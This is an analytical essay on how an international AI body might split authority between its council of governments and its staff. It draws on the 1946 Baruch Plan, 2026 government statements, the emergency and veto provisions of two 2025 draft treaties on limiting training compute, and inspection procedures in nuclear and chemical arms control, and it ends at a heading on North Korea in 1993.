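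An AI body would face a worse version of the same problem, because the states with the most computing power would be the most able to manage without that body.

But states also leave bodies that governments run. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 after other member governments repeatedly outvoted it on allowing commercial whaling. A powerful state that fears being outvoted therefore wants a veto, which a political council provides only if its voting rules include one.

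Giving powerful states a veto can keep them in a council, but it takes away much of the council's ability to bind them. If each state with a veto would let 80 per cent of proposed measures through, and each judges independently, two such states would together let 64 per cent through and five would let 33 per cent through. In practice, the blocked measures would often be the ones aimed at the veto holders, whose laboratories matter most.

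### The Baruch Plan

Governments first argued over this trade-off in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee on how to control them. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote most of the committee's report, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member.

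The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, rejected a system that relied on inspection alone. Its consultants reasoned that if governments kept their own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to judge whether each owner meant to make electricity or bombs, and few good scientists would want a career policing other people's plants. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium, run all the dangerous plants and do its own research. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be in breach, whatever the purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and still have plants on their own soil.

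Few governments have ever considered giving technical staff so much power. The staff would have been operators as well as inspectors, and would have licensed safer activities to individual countries. The line between safe and dangerous activities depended on expert judgement, which was partly mistaken. The consultants had some confidence in "denaturing", or mixing in other isotopes to spoil the material for bombs. Denaturing later proved unreliable for plutonium.

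President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the outline of the Authority but wanted to back it with the threat of swift punishment for violators. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." Each permanent member of the Security Council would have lost its veto in such cases. The United States would have given up its bombs only in stages, as the control system came into operation.

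Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. At the end of the year the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that his country could expect no goodwill from the majority in such an authority and would not put its economy in that majority's hands. The commission's vote supported his complaint, since Moscow could rely on only one of the other eleven members. A few months later the Soviet government offered to accept periodic international inspection of declared plants, but it still rejected ownership by the Authority and the loss of its veto. It tested its own bomb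 in August 1949.

Scholars disagree about why the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Among the scholars reviewed, Zaidi and Dafoe blame a combination of the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance, and conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

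Historians of the period have tended to be more pessimistic about whether any plan could have worked. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows how determined Stalin was to have a Soviet bomb, which he made an urgent priority in August 1945. If that determination was decisive, a different voting rule would have changed little.

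The episode is good evidence that a great power will refuse a body that can act against it without its consent. It is weaker evidence that councils should control staff, because Gromyko complained about other governments at least as much as about officials, and a council deciding by majority would have worried him just as much. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the later nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limiting who else got the bomb. They doubt that the major AI powers will reach a similar agreement until they share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

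### What governments said in 2026

The United States has been the most consistent opponent of global rules for AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Guterres praised "science-led governance". Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, replied that the US totally rejected global governance of AI and that AI must not be subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control" (The Korea Times, *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit*, 2026). In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries instead to use partnerships among free-market economies to seek "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

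President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said the United States would watch AI through its own Department of Justice. Kratsios delivered the American warning against global governance at the Security Council the next day, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting says he added that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

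Trump repeated the point to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's headline, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), uses "robust" instead. The difference matters because opposing robust regulation would also mean opposing strict rules at home.

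China sounds much friendlier to international institutions. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Fu Cong asked states at the Security Council on 23 September to support the UN as the main channel for governing AI, give developing countries a larger voice, and soon agree on a global framework with broad consensus. He also asked for better emergency arrangements and presented WAICO as a contribution. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. In Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

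None of this commits China to admitting inspectors. In September Fu defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive groupings that force others to take sides. In November he opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. He may have had American export controls in mind, but a Chinese official could use similar language to keep foreign experts out of a data centre.

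### Objections to a body and objections to its staff

Trump's objection would remain even if governments made every decision and the staff only advised them, because a council of governments that could bind the United States would still be, in his terms, a "globalist scheme". Kratsios's remark about bureaucracies is closer to an objection to staff, but he made it while rejecting global governance as a whole. The United States has nevertheless agreed to an incident channel with China, so it will cooperate where it keeps control of its own decisions.

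Some leaders object to any state control of AI. President Javier Milei of Argentina told the General Assembly that such control gives government "the power to limit what others may create", as quoted by Hendrix. This objection applies to national regulators as much as to international ones, and moving power from a secretariat to a council would not address it.

At the Security Council, Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should set the controls on AI nationally and that talks should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua. This position leaves room for an international forum but very little for a secretariat with its own powers. France wanted common rules and a global mechanism under the UN, but a French minister could support both and still insist that governments approve each inspection.

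The AI executives who briefed the Council also spoke more about tools for governments than about powers for international officials. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems that would let states assess advanced models and verify each other's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). International staff or national testing institutes could run such systems.

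The distinction determines what negotiators can usefully offer. Weakening the secretariat might help persuade Russia, and perhaps China if the body worked by consensus under the UN. It would do little to persuade the present American government, which says it objects to anyone outside the United States having authority over the American AI industry.

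## Designs that let staff act first and the council review

Under a time-limited power, staff may act at once, but their action lapses unless the council confirms it by a set date. This is a compromise between an independent secretariat and a council that votes on everything. Few people have tried to write such a power into an AI treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft a treaty limiting AI training. The most detailed texts since then are two 2025 drafts, both by people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

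One of these designs is in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would set up an International Superintelligence Agency, open to all states, with a conference, a council of 15 governments and a technical secretariat. The other is in a November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which keeps much of that treaty's wording. Its council would have only two members, the United States and China, and its staff would be called the Coalition Technical Body.

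Both drafts aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Both limit training to 10²⁴ FLOP and ban further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP. The book's treaty was written by people who say they are not policymakers or experts in international law and who call their numbers guesses. It would be unfair to expect precise wording from them, but anyone negotiating a real treaty would have to fill the same gaps.

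### What the Director-General could change alone

In both drafts, the technical staff normally propose changes to the rules, and the council can reject them. But when "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that must be kept in monitored facilities, and the boundaries of restricted AI research. Each change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it.

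The power is most useful for sudden jumps in efficiency, since a council could deal with gradual gains at its ordinary meetings. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, raised efficiency 7.2-fold by itself.

### A tenfold cut, day by day

In the earlier example, a published method makes training ten times more efficient, a somewhat bigger gain than the transformer brought. On day 0, the Director-General lowers the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Under either draft, the new limit binds every member immediately.

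Under the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, the 15-member council has thirty days to decide whether to keep the cut. Article III gives five seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and divides the other ten among the regions. The members first seek consensus. If they haven't reached it after 24 hours, they vote, and the cut stands if a majority of those present and voting support it. A tie defeats it. Ten members make a quorum, so the cut needs six votes if only ten members attend and all of them vote, and eight if all 15 vote.

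The treaty's notes describe a different rule, under which approval takes a simple majority of all council members, or eight votes, regardless of attendance. If three members are absent and the others split 7 to 5, the cut survives under the article but lapses under the notes.

None of the permanent members has a veto, so the ten elected members could keep the cut even if all five opposed it. But opponents who would lose a vote could still defeat the cut by staying away and denying the council a quorum. If nine governments favour the cut and six oppose it, the cut would win a vote by 9 to 6, but if the six stay away, the nine who attend are too few to hold one, and the cut lapses because the council has not approved it. The five permanent members and one ally could defeat any emergency change this way. Negotiators could prevent this by dropping the quorum requirement for a second meeting.

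Under the November draft, the cut lasts beyond thirty days only if both the United States and China approve it, and each can also veto the technical body's decisions. The article states that an emergency change remains in effect for thirty days, which could mean that a veto takes effect only after that. But Scher and colleagues comment that the body's rapid decisions stand only if no council member vetoes them. On that reading, either country could cancel the cut immediately.

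| | Book's treaty | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 governments | United States and China |
| Limit on day 0 | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Who can cancel the cut before day 30 | Unclear, perhaps a majority | Probably either government |
| Votes needed to keep it | 6 at a bare quorum, 8 if all vote | 2 of 2 |
| How opponents can end it | A tie, a majority against, or six absences | One refusal, or silence |
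| Limit on day 31 without approval | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |

On day 31 the limit is therefore 10²³ FLOP if the council has approved the cut and 10²⁴ if it hasn't. Both drafts require a country to halt any run it discovers above the limit, and the run may resume only with the agency's or the technical body's approval. If this clause covers runs that were legal when they began, a laboratory that was halfway through a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP on day 0 could still be waiting for permission to resume after the limit had gone back up.

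In the November draft, a deadlock over lowering the limit would not let laboratories start larger runs either, because every run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If China wanted the lower limit and the United States did not, Chinese inspectors could refuse each new run above 10²³ FLOP indefinitely. The Director-General's emergency power would then matter mainly for runs that the inspectors had already approved.

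A government's silence can also have opposite effects under the November draft's ordinary and emergency procedures. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the technical body may ordinarily update most definitions, subject to the council's veto. The European Union has a similar procedure for delegated acts, which the Commission uses to change details of EU law. If one government said nothing, an ordinary update would then survive, but an emergency change would lapse. If the Chinese government could not decide on the cut, staff might do better to resubmit it as an ordinary update.

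Scher and colleagues state that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", and the notes to the book's treaty contain the same phrase. The Board of Governors actually belongs to the IAEA, which is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and has its own statute. The comparison also fits the November draft poorly, because the IAEA's Board votes by majority and gives no member a veto. A closer precedent is the Special Verification Commission, in which American and Soviet delegations discussed compliance with their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The commission could act only if both sides agreed, and it had no international inspectorate to supervise. The IAEA Board's record is therefore a weak guide to how a council of two rivals would treat its staff.

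### What thirty days can achieve

An emergency cut that lapses delays a dangerous run but does not prevent it. A laboratory with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could finish a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in about 15 days. If the cut ended on day 30, the laboratory could start the next day and finish by about day 46.

So the value of the order depends heavily on the council. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, s the chance that the council confirms the order if it is, H the harm that a lasting cut would then prevent, and C the cost of thirty days under the stricter limit. The order is worthwhile if psH > C. Suppose the stricter limit costs the world $200 billion a year, or about $16 billion for thirty days, and a lasting cut would prevent $1 trillion in harm if the danger is real. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the order is worthwhile only if the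 council would confirm a justified order at least about a third of the time. A council of 15 that votes by majority might do so, but a council of two rivals might not, because either of them may own the laboratory in question.

This calculation leaves out what people could do during a month's delay. Software companies could patch weaknesses that the new model might exploit, and governments could examine the evidence. It also assumes that everyone obeys the order at once, which is easier for some rules than for others.

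The chip-cluster limit is the hardest to change for only a month. Both drafts set it at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips and initially give members 120 days to find larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. If the Director-General halved the limit to eight chips and again gave members 120 days to comply, the order would lapse 90 days before the compliance deadline.

Restrictions on research have a different problem. A thirty-day ban can delay publication of a method, but once researchers publish it, no later vote can keep it from competitors. In the worked example, the method is already public on day 0, so the Director-General can only change the training limit. The power would be more useful if laboratories had to show staff certain results before publishing them, and the drafts do provide for monitoring some restricted research.

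### Gaps in the emergency power

Neither draft defines a security risk or names anyone to check whether one exists. The Director-General presumably decides, and need not publish reasons or consult the heads of the technical divisions. American law has a similar gap. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end the use of forces in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air operations over Libya past that date, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". A Director-General who can define an emergency alone would also have considerable freedom, because a deadline depends on the definition that triggers it.

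The drafts also do not address whether the Director-General can reissue an order that has lapsed. Under the book's treaty, the council might reject a limit of 10²³ FLOP by 9 votes to 6, and the Director-General might announce a new limit of 9.9 × 10²² the next day. The nine could not dismiss the Director-General, because recall needs a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes if all 15 members vote. Six governments and a determined official could therefore keep the stricter limit in place for months against the other nine governments' wishes. The November draft is safer in this respect if a veto takes effect at once, because either government could cancel each new order, although dismissing the official who kept issuing them would require both governments.

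English ministers used a comparable power during the coronavirus pandemic. Their emergency regulations took effect immediately and lapsed after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses of Parliament approved them. Parliament sometimes debated rules that ministers had already amended. This could happen even when ministers acted in good faith, because the virus spread faster than Parliament could debate the rules. AI could likewise develop faster than a council can review staff orders. Barring staff from reissuing the same order without new evidence would help, though someone would have to judge whether the evidence was new.

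The book's treaty doesn't make clear whether the council could revoke an order early. The council oversees the secretariat and takes most decisions by majority, so perhaps it could cancel the cut on day 2. But the treaty states that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", and it does not specify when the 24 hours for seeking consensus begin. If the council rejects a change on day 2, members could reasonably disagree about whether they must obey it until day 30. Early cancellation would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would also let an angry government start lobbying within hours, before the staff had finished explaining their findings.

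Most worryingly, nothing stops the Director-General from loosening a threshold. A Director-General who believed that defenders urgently needed a better model to repair software could raise the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP for thirty days. A laboratory with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete a training run of that size in about 29 days, and the model would still exist after the order lapsed. Temporarily loosening a threshold may therefore be harder to reverse than temporarily tightening one. Negotiators could fix this by adding a sentence that limits the emergency power to stricter rules.

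The notes by If Anyone Builds It also raise the possibility of using different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each one matters and how quickly the technology might make it outdated. That seems sensible given how poorly thirty days suits the chip-cluster limit, but it would also give negotiators more to disagree about.

### Pausing runs and approving them

Both drafts contain a stronger power than the thirty-day cut. Article IV of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* lets the agency pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause has no time limit and lasts until the agency considers the runs safe. It is unclear who would sign an order to pause in this treaty, because "the agency" includes the council and the conference as well as the staff. Scher and colleagues give the power to the technical body,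 whose decisions either government can veto.

A Director-General could use a pause to get around the thirty-day limit. If the cut to 10²³ FLOP were about to expire, the staff could pause all runs between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP as a class. They would need some sign of danger from monitoring, not just a published paper on a more efficient method, but one strange result from a single run might be enough. The drafts also do not explain how similar runs must be to form a class. Pauses need an expiry date too if the council's review is to have any effect.

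The drafts differ most on who lets a run begin. In the book's treaty, a country reports any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and the run may go ahead if the agency has not responded after thirty days. In practice this comes close to requiring approval, though the notes describe it as reporting without approval. The agency can deny a run if it gets too little access to the data, and it can extend its review as often as it likes. A country can contest a long delay only by appealing to the Director-General or the council.

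The November draft requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the training site. Either side may also demand changes, and developers may use only techniques on a list that the technical body keeps. The approval requirement covers every member. If France joined, it would have no seat on the council, but a French university would still need approval from both sides for a training run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, which 80 H100 chips could do in about a week.

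These inspectors would be technical experts who represent their governments. They could read the code on the spot and decide in an afternoon, but either government could tell its inspectors to refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a dispute over tariffs. The draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but an expert who has read a rival's training code will remember some of it. Negotiators might avoid this problem by letting a neutral technical team read the code and show the two governments only its conclusions, though that would return much of the power to international staff.

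Under the book's treaty, the council can exempt medical, self-driving or safety projects from the training limits by a two-thirds vote, if the Director-General considers them safe. But it needs only a simple majority to raise the limit for everyone once the secretariat proposes this. A narrow exception is therefore harder to pass than a general relaxation, which is odd. Under the November draft, the technical body grants exceptions itself, but either government can veto them.

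### Certifying countries instead of ordering halts

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design that would avoid most of these problems by keeping international inspectors away from laboratories. Its International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies or models, an approach known as jurisdictional certification. National regulators would license and inspect the laboratories, and the organisation would check whether each country's oversight met minimum international standards.

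Other states would penalise an uncertified country by banning imports of goods whose supply chains included its AI, and they could also stop selling it specialised chips. Trager and colleagues propose making these trade bans a condition of certification. Normally governments have to act together to punish a rule-breaker, and each is tempted to leave it to the others. Under this proposal, each government would already have the ban in its own law and would risk its own certificate if it failed to apply it, so the rule-breaker would be punished unless governments acted together to prevent it.

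The device also makes certification more political. If withdrawing a certificate automatically shuts a country's AI products out of dozens of markets, whoever withdraws it is imposing sanctions. Governments will want to control that decision, however technical the assessment behind it. At the Financial Action Task Force, one of the proposal's models, experts assess each country's defences against money laundering, but the member governments decide by consensus which countries go on its public lists. Trager and colleagues suggest a mixed board, with seats for technical experts, civil society, and states with and without advanced AI industries. They want its decision-making to guard against states using the organisation for unrelated political ends.

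Under certification, the response to the tenfold saving in the worked example would depend on the national regulator. A capable regulator could halt the affected runs the same day without asking any council, and Trager and colleagues count this speed as an advantage over an agency modelled on the IAEA. A reluctant regulator could do nothing until a later review found fault with it. The immediate decision would thus stay with the government that might gain most from an exception, and the argument from credible commitment is a reason to avoid that.

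Aviation has a working version of the trade penalty. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator found that Mexico's safety oversight fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. The penalty mattered to Mexico because its airlines needed the American market. But the United States made the finding itself instead of leaving it to the International Civil Aviation Organization. Few countries also seem likely to ban all goods made with American or Chinese AI, so the threat would be weakest against the two countries where it matters most.

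*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on a narrower penalty. An international agency would certify national regulation, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Chips are easier to control than finished goods. Belfield notes that many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Still, the ban would be weakest against countries that design or make the chips, especially the United States. Belfield also concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for computing power. The thirty-day power in the MIRI drafts was created for that emergency.

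### Other ways to divide the power

Governments could agree on the consequence in advance and let experts decide when it applies. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty takes this approach. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises it as a pause that begins when AI safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. No council would need to meet during a crisis. But "unacceptable" is a value judgement, and the risk of false or blocked pauses would depend on how many institutes had to agree. If any one of ten could start a pause, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false pause that year would be 40 per cent. If all ten had to agree, a government that controlled its own institute could block every pause.

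*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) would divide the work by subject. In its Global AI Treaty Organisation, governments would have a veto over the basic ethical standards, and independent working groups would write the technical ones. AI companies would also be members, partly because Bayer thinks companies agree on standards more easily than rival states do, though the companies might agree on standards that suit themselves. To enforce the rules, the organisation would require a contract with providers of the interfaces that connect other software to advanced models, and violators could lose their access keys. This could work for models that companies run on their own servers, but it would do little about models whose weights anyone can download, because people can run those without the provider's interface.

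Proposals from 2026 leave more of the division of authority between staff and council to later negotiation. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention commits states to general aims and leaves specific duties to later agreements. The best-known success is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which contained no binding cuts. States agreed to those two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

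Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, borrows from the Vienna Convention but reverses the order, applying a limit on training compute from the start because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. States would postpone only the conditions for relaxing the limit, which a new organisation would propose within five years and the parties would have to accept. Finke considered making any relaxation depend on an expert council's approval. He expects that governments would see this as a loss of sovereignty and be less willing to sign, since they might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious.

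If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government that wanted the limit gone would therefore only have to keep refusing to agree, just as opponents of an emergency cut only have to wait until day 30. To make this harder, Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of states might be enough. He also points out that developers who expect a limit to expire can prepare in advance to train larger models. Laboratories could do the same during the Director-General's thirty days by assembling data and reserving chips for day 31.

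Governments could also leave early. Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. He argues that members need time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. Both MIRI drafts require twelve months' notice, and the book's treaty also requires the departing state to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. The longer notice gives the staff's decisions more force, because a government cannot quickly escape an emergency order by withdrawing. It may also make governments more reluctant to join.

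## How quickly councils can act: starting an inspection

Emergency powers for staff make sense mainly if councils of governments are too slow. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties allow a partial test, because their negotiators had to decide who could send inspectors to a site that a government wanted to keep closed, and how long the decision to send them could take. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council objects within 12 hours. A test-ban inspection needs the council's approval within four days. At the IAEA, the Director General asks for access, and the Board can support the request but has no deadline for doing so.

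### Twelve hours to stop a chemical inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and begins preparing a team. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Its discussions may not delay the inspectors. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team arrives in the country.

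Stopping the inspection takes three-quarters of all 41 members, which is 31 votes. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision, so if both have seats, opponents need 31 of the other 39 votes. An ambassador who doesn't vote while waiting for instructions from home has the same effect as one who votes for the inspection.

The inspected state then has much longer than the Council did. The Convention's verification annex gives it up to 108 hours after the team lands to provide access to the site, while the two sides negotiate the site's boundary and what the state may cover. Even if the team landed 12 hours after the request, it might not enter the site until the end of the fifth day.

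### Ninety-six hours to approve a test-ban inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. Its inspection procedure therefore exists only on paper, but the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) sets it out almost hour by hour:

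- At hour 0, a member state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General.
- By hour 6, the Director-General informs the accused state and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours.
- By hour 96, the Council votes. The inspection needs at least 30 of the 51 members.
- By day 6, the inspectors arrive in the country.
- Within 25 days of the approval, they send the Council a progress report. The inspection continues unless a majority of all members, 26, votes within 72 hours to end it.

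An accused state that takes all 72 hours to answer still leaves the Council at least 18 hours to consider the answer. According to the American government's article-by-article analysis, waiting is also risky for the state because the Council may approve the inspection before the answer arrives.

The treaty thus combines a green-light rule for starting an inspection with a red-light rule for continuing it. More intrusive steps, namely drilling for radioactive samples or staying beyond 60 days, need new approval from a majority of all members.

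### The IAEA's open-ended procedure

Most states without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement based on a model the IAEA published in the early 1970s. Under this model, the IAEA must consult the state before a special inspection, and inspectors may enter additional locations only with the state's agreement. A state that refuses can take the dispute to arbitration, and choosing the three arbitrators could take two months. The Board can avoid this wait by deciding that access is "essential and urgent" and calling on the state to provide it without delay. The model sets no deadline for the Board's decision.

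### How many governments can stop an inspection

The figures in the table apply when neither the requesting state nor the inspected state sits on the council. The IAEA figures are for a vote by all 35 Board members, because the Board decides such matters by a majority of members present and voting.

| | Chemical weapons | Test ban | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A member state | A member state | The Director General |
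| Council's deadline | 12 hours | 96 hours | None |
| If the council does nothing | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection | Access depends on the state's consent |
| Votes that decide | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it | 18 of 35 to support it |
| Governments needed to stop it | 31 voting against | 22 withholding approval | 18 voting against |

Abstentions affect the three rules differently. Suppose that about 40 per cent of each council favours an inspection, 25 per cent opposes it and the rest abstain. On the chemical council, the inspection goes ahead because only 10 members vote against it, far fewer than the 31 needed to stop it. On the test-ban council, only 20 members vote in favour, so the request fails. The IAEA's Board approves the request by 14 votes to 9 because it doesn't count abstentions. A government accused of testing a bomb could therefore avoid an inspection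 without persuading anyone of its innocence, as long as 22 members of the test-ban council abstained. Under the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could probably stop an inspection alone.

A short deadline speeds up inspections only under a red-light rule. Suppose that 40 of the 51 governments on the test-ban council favour an inspection, but only 70 per cent of them can instruct their ambassadors in time. The request gets 28 votes and fails, although nearly four-fifths of the council wanted it. Under the chemical rule, late instructions would help the inspectors. If 35 of 41 governments opposed an inspection and 70 per cent of them sent instructions in time, they would have about 25 votes, too few to stop it.

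### Why negotiators chose different rules

In 1984, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of the chemical weapons treaty that allowed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, notes that some observers saw this as posturing, since nobody expected the Soviet Union to agree. When Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he would agree, the American government had to consider what foreign inspectors might see in the United States. Its arms controllers and intelligence agencies disagreed, and in July 1991 it proposed a much weaker procedure. Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands opposed any weakening. The discovery after the Gulf War that Saddam Hussein had evaded IAEA inspections strengthened their case. The United States eventually accepted a compromise, which Australia drafted using British ideas, that kept short-notice inspections but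 let states protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

Some of the same diplomats then negotiated the test ban. This time the United States wanted a red-light rule, because some evidence of an explosion disappears quickly. Aftershocks fade, and inspectors can detect one telltale gas, xenon-133, for only about two weeks. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel worried more about harassment and spying, and wanted two-thirds or three-quarters of the council to have to approve an inspection.

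The chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a simple majority, or 26 votes. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, replied that an inspection was a matter of substance and should need two-thirds, or 34. In August 1996 the two governments settled on 30, halfway between, after Sha made clear that China could not sign otherwise. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* lists abuse of inspections as one of only two issues on which China held firm late in the talks.

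The technical case for speed was at least as strong for the test ban as for chemical weapons, yet the test ban got the slower rule. One reason may have been that test-ban inspections are more intrusive, since they can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and include flights over the area. But two nuclear powers bargained over the final number, and negotiators of an AI agreement should probably expect something similar.

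The diplomats also discarded an Australian proposal that could suit AI, which set a different rule for each kind of evidence. A request based on the treaty's own monitoring stations would go ahead unless two-thirds of the council objected, while one based only on a government's intelligence would need two-thirds in favour. An AI body could similarly make it easier to start an inspection based on its own chip monitors than one based on a rival government's intelligence. Both Australia and Iran wanted the early, less intrusive phase to start under a red-light rule and the later phase to need approval. The final treaty reversed this order, so the vote that is hardest to win comes at the start, when the evidence is freshest.

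The IAEA's procedure is looser because negotiators wanted to limit the burden on civil nuclear industries. The model agreement requires the Agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed. Even after the discoveries in Iraq, the Board expected special inspections to be rare.

### Why nobody has used the chemical rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for challenge inspections is the fastest of the three, but no state is publicly known to have requested one since the convention entered into force in April 1997. The OPCW (2025) was still reporting on its readiness for one because successive review conferences had asked it to stay prepared.

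One explanation is deterrence. Johnson compares challenge inspections to random drug tests for athletes, which discourage cheating because they could come at any time. Deterrence may work on many states, but it can't be the whole explanation. By the time *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) was published, researchers had documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that inspectors, with the new authorities' support, were still finding undeclared munitions there in May 2026.

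States also have less confrontational options. They can ask another member for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or ask the OPCW to investigate an alleged attack. The International Peace Institute (2017) reported that a team for such an investigation could deploy in under 24 hours. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples on British soil. The experts could identify the poison without Russia's permission, but this gave them no access to Russian laboratories. These options work well for establishing that someone used a chemical weapon, but are much less effective for finding out who is hiding one.

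A third possibility is that requests are too risky for the states that make them. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a rival has a hidden stockpile, and inspectors would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it after the rival had several days to move it. The government would get proof only 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the rival could claim that inspectors had cleared it. The Council also reviews whether the request was an abuse and can consider making the requesting state pay some of the costs. The rival could also make its own request the next day, and the 12-hour rule would make that request almost impossible to stop.

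The red-light rule may even add to this reluctance. Under the chemical rule, the requesting state would bear nearly all the responsibility for an inspection, whereas at least 30 governments would share it under the test-ban rule.

All three explanations predict few or no requests, so their absence alone cannot show which is right. The Syrian case is evidence against relying on deterrence, and the Salisbury case suggests that governments prefer to avoid a direct confrontation even when they publicly accuse another state. If risk to the requester is the main obstacle, letting the secretariat start inspections would help. The IAEA's Director General already has that power and used it in 1993.

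### North Korea in 1993

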